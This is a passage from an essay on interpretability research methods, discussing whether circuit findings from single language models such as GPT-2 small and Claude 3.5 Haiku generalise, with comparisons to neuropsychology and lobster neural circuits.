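Here m is the number of models in each family and r is the correlation between models in the same family, from 0 (no more alike than unrelated models) to 1 (identical in the relevant respect). If r is 0.8, ten models from two families of five provide about as much evidence as 2.4 independent models. The bound is then roughly 72%, compared with 26% for ten independent models. The 0.8 is invented, and the true value probably differs between mechanisms. Models from different companies aren't fully independent either, since their developers often train on overlapping text from the web and copy each other's designs.

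A team with time for only a few more models should therefore choose siblings if its claim is about one recipe, and models from other families if its claim is about language models in general, even if that means studying fewer models.

### Knowing why a mechanism forms

This arithmetic assumes that the researcher knows nothing about why the mechanism is there. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of copper doesn't need to repeat the measurement on hundreds more, because chemists have good reasons to expect all pure copper to behave alike. An interpretability researcher with a comparable reason could also generalise from very few cases.

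Induction heads are the best candidate for a finding that carries over from one network to others. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", the head helps the model complete the next "Mrs" with "Dalloway". Trott points out that this function is closely tied to next-token prediction, which training rewards. This is a reason to expect induction heads in any transformer trained on text that repeats itself.

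An explanation like this also predicts which models should lack the mechanism. In an induction circuit, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so that the induction head can find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. A model with only one attention layer cannot carry out both steps. Training would also not favour the circuit if the text never repeated itself. Testing a few models that should lack the mechanism may be more informative than testing ten that should have it, since the explanation could be wrong about where the mechanism is absent as well as where it is present.

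A persuasive causal explanation can still be wrong. Nanda recalls a study of small networks in which the team proposed an algorithm before seeing the main evidence. The algorithm was based on representation theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with symmetry. The evidence seemed to confirm the proposal, and Nanda felt very confident in it. Later work found that the networks were using a different algorithm, also based on representation theory. If a function is useful, most models will probably perform it somehow, but there may be several ways to do so.

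### The dispute over single patients

Neuropsychologists have argued about similar questions since the 1980s. They study people with brain damage to learn how the undamaged mind works, and some of their most influential evidence comes from individuals. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Can Stumble When They Make Conclusions from Examining Single Patients* mentions one of them, Henry Molaison. Surgeons removed his hippocampus to treat his epilepsy, and his case started a new line of research on memory.

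Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued for studying one patient at a time. He made a stronger claim in the subtitle of a conference paper from the same year, *Theoretical and Methodological Considerations in Aphasia Research and Practice*, which says that valid inferences are possible only from single-patient studies. He objected to group studies because researchers can't know beforehand which patients have the same underlying damage. Suppose half of a group can read but not spell, and the other half can spell but not read. On average the group is moderately bad at both, though no patient in it is.

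Caramazza relied on the universality assumption, rather than a large sample, to generalise from one patient to everyone else. Neuropsychologists use this term for the assumption that healthy people do not differ qualitatively in how their cognitive systems are organised. Two patients may have very different minds after their strokes, but if they started with the same organisation, researchers can learn something about it from each of them.

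In *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, Elkhonon Goldberg complained that neuropsychologists often go from proving that something exists to claiming that it is universal. In his view, they explain the rarity of a pattern of damage by saying that strokes seldom hit one mental component so neatly, and don't consider that the patient's mind may have been unusual from the start. Robertson and colleagues (1993), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology Is More Than Single-Case Studies*, argued that group designs are the best way to study whether the mind has separate components. Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, thought the debate between single-case and group studies was unprofitable and wanted researchers to ask how best to form useful abstractions.

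Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito (2017), in *Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption*, describe a generalisation that failed. In 1978, Bisiach and Luzzatti reported two patients in Milan who left out the details on the left side when asked to picture the Piazza del Duomo. The pattern resembled visual neglect, in which people with damage to the right side of the brain ignore things on their left. From these cases and later group studies, Bisiach and colleagues concluded that neglect came from a mental map that was missing one half. But a 1994 study that analysed patients both individually and as a group found the problem with imagined scenes in only about a third of patients with visual neglect. The two original patients proved that the condition exists, but they were weak evidence of how common it is. Even if they had been chosen at random, the result would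 have been compatible with 78% of patients not having it.

Other findings from single cases have been replicated. When surgeons temporarily inactivated a nerve tract in an awake patient, he began to mark the midpoints of lines far to the right of centre. He was left-handed and had some language functions in the right side of his brain, so his brain might have been atypical, but several right-handed patients later showed the same effect. Bartolomeo and colleagues recommend this kind of replication, in which researchers study several individuals in depth without averaging their results. Caramazza and McCloskey favoured the same approach in 1988.

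Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, take a similar middle position and show what group studies and case studies can each do. One hypothesis held that people with a certain reading disorder can't read invented words because they have trouble processing speech sounds. Across a group of patients with impaired reading, the two problems were correlated. Researchers then described a man, H.B., who was as bad with speech sounds as many of these patients but read invented words normally. His case counts strongly against the idea that trouble with speech sounds necessarily causes trouble reading invented words. The group study could not have found him, because it had selected people who read badly.

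Interpretability researchers could make the same sampling mistake. If they examine only models that close brackets well and find the circuit in all of them, they can't conclude that the circuit produces the skill. They should also look for models that have the circuit but perform badly.

In other cases one patient isn't enough. A theory of speech production predicted that patients who made more errors of meaning would also make more errors of sound that happened to form real words. Testing this required comparing a series of patients, and Nickels and Howard found that the relationship did not hold.

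Neuropsychology also resembles interpretability in how long it takes to study one case in depth. Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017), in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*, say that studying one patient can take months or years of specially designed experiments and usually yields one publication. They blame such incentives for the decline of single-case work, especially among younger researchers, and note that the journal *Brain* no longer considers single cases. They are defending their own method, and they don't measure how much the incentives contributed. Their argument about large datasets is stronger. If most experiments on one mental process also involve another, combining 500 of them will not separate the two.

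### How far the comparison with patients goes

Caramazza's warning about averages applies to networks. If half of the sibling networks in a set close brackets with attention heads and the other half with MLPs, an average over them will describe a mixed mechanism that no model uses.

Researchers who study networks have several large advantages over neuropsychologists, though. Neuropsychologists rarely know what a patient's brain was like before the injury, can't choose where the damage falls and have to allow for recovery. A network researcher can keep an intact copy, remove any part and restore it afterwards. Self-repair can still mislead, but the researcher can watch it happen. Bartolomeo and colleagues quote Tim Shallice's remark that replication becomes impossible if every patient is unique. By contrast, anyone can download GPT-2 small and repeat an experiment on exactly the same network.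 This makes existence claims far easier to check than in neuropsychology, but it doesn't help to establish general claims, because every copy of GPT-2 small is the same case.

The universality assumption is harder to defend for networks than for human brains. Human brains share a species, a basic anatomy and a long evolutionary history, yet the assumption has sometimes failed even for them. Language models can differ in architecture, size and training data, and developers keep adding new kinds. Neuropsychologists also knew that a left-handed patient might be atypical, because handedness is linked to how the brain is organised. Interpretability researchers have few such signs that a network is atypical.

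### Different circuits with the same behaviour

Similar behaviour can have different causes, even within one species and one small circuit. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the pyloric rhythm, in which a few types of nerve cell in the lobster's stomach system fire in a fixed order. They built a simplified computer model with three cells and seven synapses, the connections between cells. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each synapse.

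About 20% of the simulated circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst. Of all the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within the lobsters' range on every measure. These circuits had very different cell and synapse properties. In one pair with nearly identical rhythms, every property the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three.

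The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, the two cell types that follow the pacemaker. It was almost always weak, exceeding 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits, although the researchers had tested values up to 100. The other six synapses took every value tested, including zero.

Someone who measured one of these circuits perfectly would know its seven synapse strengths but could not tell from them that all but one could vary widely. Experiments on that circuit could show the effect of changing one strength while the rest stay fixed, but they could easily miss combinations of changes that compensate for each other. This is a better argument for studying several networks than the general worry about small samples, because it identifies something that a precise description of one network can leave out.

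The simulations don't show how much real lobsters vary. The 2.2% is a share of the combinations the researchers chose to try, and growing animals may reach only some of them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether such databases can show how much real animals vary and concluded that the question remained open. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important properties of this circuit vary twofold to sixfold in living animals. Crabs all coped well with large changes in their environment, but extreme conditions made their rhythms break down and exposed differences between individuals. Two language models that perform equally well on a standard test could likewise behave differently on unusual inputs if they rely on different mechanisms.

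The comparison with artificial networks holds in one important respect. Training adjusts a network's weights according to its output, so many different sets of weights may work equally well. But training starts from particular weights and improves them step by step, rather than picking at random from all the settings that work, so it may lead most networks of the same design to the same few solutions. Researchers therefore can't use the lobster results to predict how much these networks will differ, but they can measure it directly by training the same design from new seeds and inspecting every weight.

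## Detailed studies of one model and what they established

*Interpretability in the Wild* is a detailed study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Kevin Wang and four colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced this one behaviour from the model's output back to the words of the prompt.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

GPT-2 small has to finish prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, John, appears twice. One way to get the answer is to find all the names, discard any that appear twice and output the remaining one. The researchers wanted to know whether the model does something like this, and which of its 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) are involved.

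They made prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference:

logit difference = logit of the right name − logit of the wrong name

Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). This measure compares just the two names. Across all possible next words, GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

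To find the heads, the researchers developed a variant of activation patching called path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output and lets the change spread through all later layers, so it can't distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that merely informs another head. Path patching tests one route at a time. The replacement activations come from sentences with the same grammar but three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", in which no name repeats. To test the route from head A to head B, the experimenter takes these steps:

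1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the three-name sentence, saving all activations.
2. Run the original again, giving A its output from the three-name sentence and holding every other head at its original output. Record the input that B would now receive.
3. Run the original once more with B receiving the recorded input, and let everything after B respond normally.
4. Measure how far the logit difference has moved.

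The final logits can take the place of B, which shows how much A affects the answer directly.

The researchers worked backwards from the model's output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the score of the right name. From the end of the sentence, these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers called them name movers and asked which heads make them attend to "Mary" rather than "John". By repeating this question, they worked back to the early layers and identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

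| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record there that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name repeats |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Find the word after the first "John" and give the same signal |
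| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The end of the sentence | Read the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | The end | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The end | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The end | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

S-inhibition (subject-inhibition) heads pass on which name repeats and where it first appeared, and the researchers tested the two separately. They first patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which Mary and John had swapped places at the start, so that the position was wrong but the name was right. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". When they kept the position right and made the repeated name random, it fell only to 2.45. GPT-2 small therefore relies more on where the repeated name first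 appeared than on what the name is.

Two of the classes were surprising. Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated text, but here their output points to the first "John". Someone who knew only their earlier role would have mispredicted this one. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. The researchers guessed that these heads reduce the model's confidence, which limits the penalty during training when it is wrong.

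The researchers found the backup name movers while checking whether the circuit was missing any parts. They removed all three name movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started doing the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one of these, head 6 in layer 10, attends to the right name in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference, compared with 0.21 when the main name movers are removed. Nanda cites this self-repair as an existence proof.

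### Three tests of the circuit

A list of heads and roles can sound convincing and still be wrong, so *Interpretability in the Wild* proposed three tests.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

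A circuit can pass this test and still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness is meant to catch this. The experimenter removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the full model, and then compares what is left:

incompleteness = | circuit without K − full model without K |

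If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing any set of its heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model should leave their scores close. There are too many possible sets to test them all. Removing randomly chosen sets, or one whole class of heads at a time, produced small gaps. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. (The faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence.) The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

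Minimality tests whether the circuit includes unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. With those heads removed, every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of its original value, though some changed it by little more than that.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation. The researchers found the simpler circuit's flaw by removing whole classes of heads, a loss the full model could compensate for but the simpler circuit couldn't.

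The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause it to make errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John a third time instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence was not itself the cause. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found this method without knowing the circuit.

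### From GPT-2 small to other models

Most of these results, including the 26 heads, their roles and all the scores, concern one network, GPT-2 small, and one kind of sentence. Other researchers have since retested the circuit under changed conditions. The account of GPT-2 small itself has gaps. The original researchers didn't explain what the MLPs contribute, although the model fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer. They also couldn't fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

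Their evidence about other models was slight, and the first attempt to extend the finding gave a mixed result. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up in the same family, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer. But some of these heads did not attend to either name, which suggested something more complicated than name movers.

The researchers compared their work to the study of model organisms, such as fruit flies, which teaches biologists about other species. They expected to see the phenomena they had described in "broader circumstances". This prediction is about kinds of mechanism, such as heads that compensate for one another or work against the right answer, so it could be true even if no other model had the same circuit. They were more cautious about self-repair itself, saying more work was needed to see whether it occurred elsewhere. They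 suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Three years after the Redwood study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined a much larger model, the company's commercial Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces about a dozen of the model's behaviours, from adding numbers to refusing harmful requests. It uses attribution graphs, a method that the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced on a smaller, 18-layer model.

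The method's basic units are features, patterns of activity that usually correspond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas". Individual neurons are harder to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Building an attribution graph for a prompt then involves four steps:

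1. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder.
2. Copy the attention patterns from the real model, and add "error nodes" that make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature directly adds to each later feature and to the output.
4. Delete the features and links that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand.

The result is a diagram of the steps that lead to one answer to one prompt. The diagram describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Haiku and test it by intervening on Haiku itself.

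*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as its introductory example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

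The team then suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features would have made no difference.

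Such a swap is good evidence that the intermediate step exists and affects the answer, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. These interventions can also push features well beyond their usual range. The team needed stronger injections to change the answer when the features represented places that aren't US states.

### Planning a rhyme

In another example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, the token that separates the two lines, before Haiku had written any of the second. This surprised the researchers, who had expected Haiku, which produces one word at a time, to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

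When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each position in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

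The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. In the graph for the word "like", they promoted comparisons, which would set up "like a starving rabbit". Choosing an ending early and writing towards it is much closer to what people mean by planning than predicting a later word is.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes. Even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan. They call their examples "existence proofs" and say the sample is undoubtedly biased.

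### Looking for the same plan in open models

Only Anthropic can run these experiments on Haiku. Maar, Paperno and colleagues object in *What's the plan?* (2026) that the evidence for planning consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that nobody else can reproduce it. Outsiders can only test whether other models do the same thing, which is a different question.

Maar and colleagues tested rhyming in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of two rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in that rhyme. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activations at a single position while the model wrote the second line. Adding it at the last word of the first line shifted the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two of Google's open models.

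Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "universal", but this depends on what counts as planning. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. A model that improvises would look back at that word when it needed a rhyme, so changing the word's representation would change the rhyme in that model too. They also have evidence that the second line's earlier words matter. When they deleted the first line and had each model choose the last word of the second line again, the original rhyme still came up more often than chance, which suggests that the line had been leading towards it. Improvisation could produce some of the same effect, though, if a model ends its line as soon as a rhyming word happens to fit.

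In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explicitly distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. They built feature circuits for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The larger models start the second line of a couplet with little planning, then retrieve the sound they need from the first line near the end of the second. Steering that sound changed the rhyme as intended up to about 40% of the time, but the rest of the line suited the new rhyme no better than the original wording had.

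Hanna and Ameisen did find backward planning over a very short distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Qwen-3 14B usually did, and suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The smallest models always chose "a". They also note that circuits for two-step recall in Gemma-2 2B look similar to those in Claude, so the Dallas result may carry over to other models better than the rhyming result does.

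Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the newline plan in 14 models from three families. They took a prompt such as one ending in "fright", replaced the activations at the newline with those from a matching prompt ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". This happened 67% of the time in Gemma-3 27B and between 0% and 7% of the time in the other 13 models. Those 13 included Llama-3.1 70B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The rates come from only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues had singled out the same Gemma-3 model using a different method.

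The closest attempt to repeat Anthropic's experiment, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), injected rhyme features at the newline in much smaller models, of up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one version of the test on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. The injection was therefore strong enough to affect the text, but it didn't redirect the rhyme at the end of the line. Jacopin then replaced all of the model's activations at the newline with those from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed to match in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance.

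Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation. The models were much smaller than Haiku, their transcoders had far fewer features, and the rhyme features came from a different search method. The last experiment avoids the problems with transcoders, but it covers only one model.

Together, these studies don't refute the claim that Haiku keeps a usable rhyme plan at the newline, but they are strong evidence against a general version of it. Some of the other models tested also keep such a plan, but most don't.

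### What a shallower survey would have missed

If the Redwood team had studied fifty models in 2022 instead of one, it would have needed a measurement that a computer could repeat without much human judgement. An obvious choice would have been to remove each attention head in turn and rank the heads by how much performance dropped.

Removing heads one at a time in GPT-2 small would probably have led to the wrong conclusion. Removing all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, reduces the logit difference by only 5%, so removing them one at a time would make them look unimportant. The backup heads would also look unimportant, because they do little until the name movers are removed. Extending the survey to fifty models would have repeated the mistake wherever self-repair occurs, and the agreement between models might have made the results look more reliable.

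The Redwood researchers noticed the problem because they already had good evidence of what the name movers did, and the result of removing them contradicted it. Once they had described self-repair, others could design a measurement for it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare a head's direct effect on the right word's logit with what happens when they replace the head's output:

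self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word. Removing the head should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda applied this to ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and found self-repair across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The study answered the question the Redwood team had left open and changed the explanation. Possibly 30% of the repair comes from the normalising step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so this step magnifies what the remaining parts contribute,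 without requiring backup heads or dropout.

In further work on GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to the two negative name movers. These heads normally lower the score of the name that the name movers promote, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. The backup heads instead contribute by attending more to the right name.

Some tests would have been similarly misleading in the work on rhyme. Ma and Rui first trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read the coming rhyme from a model's activations, and found clear rhyme information at the newline in the largest model of each of their three families. Patching showed that only Gemma-3 27B uses the information there, so a survey that used only probes would have wrongly reported a planning site in all three. Single-head tests would also have missed the effect in Gemma-3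 27B. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, and neither did patching the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word, but patching five heads together changed the rhyme 46% of the time.

Surveys can also be detailed. Ma and Rui's patching test was practical to run on 14 models, and it corrected the impression that the probes gave. But they knew to test the newline because of the Haiku study. In both cases, later researchers learned what to measure from detailed work on one model, and broader work then showed how widely the finding held.

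### The objection that the tasks are easy

Critics of these case studies also object to the choice of task. A team that will spend months on one behaviour has a strong incentive to choose one it expects to understand. *Interpretability in the Wild* says the name task was chosen partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Success on such a task reveals little about how well the same methods would explain how a model writes an argument or decides whether to deceive someone.

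Researchers also keep using a task because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the name task because the task "has the right shape". The answer is a single token, the prompts are easy to vary, and earlier circuit studies are available for comparison. These are sensible reasons for one project, but if every project follows them, the field will learn more and more about the same few behaviours.

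Rhyme has a similar advantage. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an exhaustive search for other subjects where planning could be found in small models. Code and cooking didn't work because the transcoders had no distinct sets of features for them. The transcoders do have such features for rhymes, probably because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. The models may plan code in some other way that these tools can't detect, so rhyme may be the best-studied kind of planning because it is the easiest to detect.

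The mechanism behind one kind of planning may not explain another, even in the same model. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information to later words. These heads contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think that models learn to plan one common task at a time. A reviewer worried about generality might therefore do better to ask for a test on a second task than on a second model.

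Defenders can reply that an existence claim doesn't need a typical example, and that an easy task can even strengthen a negative lesson. If completing a short sentence about two people involves backup heads, heads that oppose the right answer and routes that a careful team couldn't find, there is little reason to expect harder behaviour to be simpler. Easy tasks also help researchers develop methods, because errors in an explanation are easier to spot.

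Another reply, from Lindsey and colleagues, is to rely less on guessing the mechanism beforehand. Attribution graphs show whichever features contributed to an answer, so they can contradict what the researchers expected, as they did with the rhyme. The team says the overall picture is usually clear within an hour or two of having a graph, and researchers can try many more prompts than the Redwood team could. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because people still choose the prompts and the transcoder misses some features.

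These replies work well for claims that something exists but badly for claims about how understandable language models are. For judging understandability, the Haiku team's estimate that its graphs were satisfying for a quarter of prompts is more useful than any of its individual successes, but the estimate is rough and the team chose the prompts itself. Researchers could run a better test on just one model by drawing behaviours at random from ordinary use before anyone looked inside it, and reporting every failure.

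## Experiments that look for the same mechanism in several models

When Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis in 2020, they also considered a possibility between a periodic table of features and a separate study of each important model. In a passage that Trott quotes, they imagine that some lessons carry over from one model to the next and researchers have to learn the rest from scratch for each model.

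Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) recount in *A Toy Model of Universality* that Olah and colleagues found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in the early layers of many image networks. The circuits behind these detectors were also analogous across networks.

Later experiments, in language models and in very small networks, mostly suggest that mechanisms are partly shared across models. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models trained on code, argues that researchers have usually treated universality as a yes-or-no question when different aspects of it have different answers. For example, the same languages share more of their circuitry in each of the models studied, but the amount they share varies from model to model.

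### Five ways in which circuits can match

Trott separates five such aspects, or axes, drawing on how neuroscientists compare cells by function, timing and connections. The table applies them to the invented bracket-closing circuit.

| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the components do | Every sibling model has heads that select the right closing bracket |
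| Developmental | When they form in training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | The heads are about halfway through the network |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | The heads use the output of previous-token heads |
| Configurational | The geometry of their weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

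Only the functional match is essential, but the others help researchers find the mechanism. They know which stage of training to inspect if it always forms at the same time, and which part of the network to inspect if it always sits at the same depth.

Whether two functions match depends on how detailed their descriptions are. "Selects the right bracket" describes something in every model that can do the task, while "counts open brackets with one head and compares types with another" may describe only a few. A vague enough description will fit every model that can do the task, so a claim that a function recurs is informative only if some of the models could have failed the test.

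### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated text, became the standard example of a mechanism that recurs across models. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported that these heads form after a model has trained on roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024) found the same pattern in the Pythia family, where induction heads in most models formed soon after 2 billion tokens.

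Trott finds that induction heads match on four of the five axes. They do the same job in models of various sizes, develop along similar paths, sit at similar relative depths, and work with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The last of these, the relational match, is the least informative because the usual definition of an induction circuit already includes the previous-token head.

Researchers agree about the mechanism behind induction heads but still dispute how much the heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Finding the same heads in more models wouldn't resolve this, because the dispute is about their effects.

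### A dispute over networks that combine rearrangements

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality on tasks simple enough to reverse-engineer completely. They trained small networks to combine the elements of a group. In mathematics, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third and a way of undoing each one. Their main example was S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements a and b, the network has to output ab, the single rearrangement equivalent to doing b and then a. Researchers still use this task. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains networks on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and tests them on the rest, which they can get right only by learning the rule.

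Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks solve the task with what mathematicians call representations. A representation assigns each rearrangement a matrix, written ρ(a), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two rearrangements. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score every possible answer c, and choose the highest.

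score of c = trace of ρ(ab) · ρ(c⁻¹)

Here c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When c equals ab, the product of the two matrices is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. S5 has six representations that could contribute to the answer, and a network can add up the scores from several of them.

In the network they studied most closely, scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the remaining 15% did not hurt performance. They then trained four seeds of each of two architectures on seven groups and found the same signs of the algorithm in all of them. But the networks differed in which representations they learned. Across 50 seeds on S5, most networks used two representations, some used more, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers, despite having more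 parameters, consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks.

Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, the claim that all networks draw on one family of circuits, and against strong universality, the claim that similarly trained networks learn the same circuits. They concluded that reverse-engineering a single network isn't enough to understand how networks behave in general.

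This study was much broader than most reviewers would demand, but another team soon rejected its account of the algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up to train 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the rearrangements of six objects. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in one trivial case. Instead, nearly every neuron seemed to sort rearrangements into cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move a given object to a given place.

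Suppose a neuron tests whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Rearrangement b moves that object to some place k. Rearrangement a then brings to place 1 whatever is in some place m. The object therefore ends up in place 1 exactly when k and m are the same. The network gives the five possible values of m the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, gives k the same numbers with their signs reversed, and adds the two:

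total = value(m) − value(k), which is 0 only if k = m

Neurons in these networks output zero whenever their total input is negative, so one neuron detects only some of the mismatches, and another with the signs reversed detects the rest. With enough of these tests, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

Most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm fits the coset account equally well, and Stander and colleagues couldn't reproduce the rest. For instance, if a network counts how many cosets ab and c share, its scores will correlate with the trace formula even though it never computes a trace. Another S5 network would have shown the same correlation, so testing more networks couldn't have distinguished the two accounts.

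Interventions were much better at distinguishing the two accounts. Stander and colleagues replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, so that each neuron could detect mismatches in both directions. This change should help if, as the coset account holds, the neurons only need to tell zero from non-zero. Accuracy was perfect across the 128 networks and the loss (the error that training minimises) fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. Reversing the signs on one side of the sum reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, also as the coset account predicts. Nanda, who supervised the original study, had felt very confident in the matrix account, which was mistaken.

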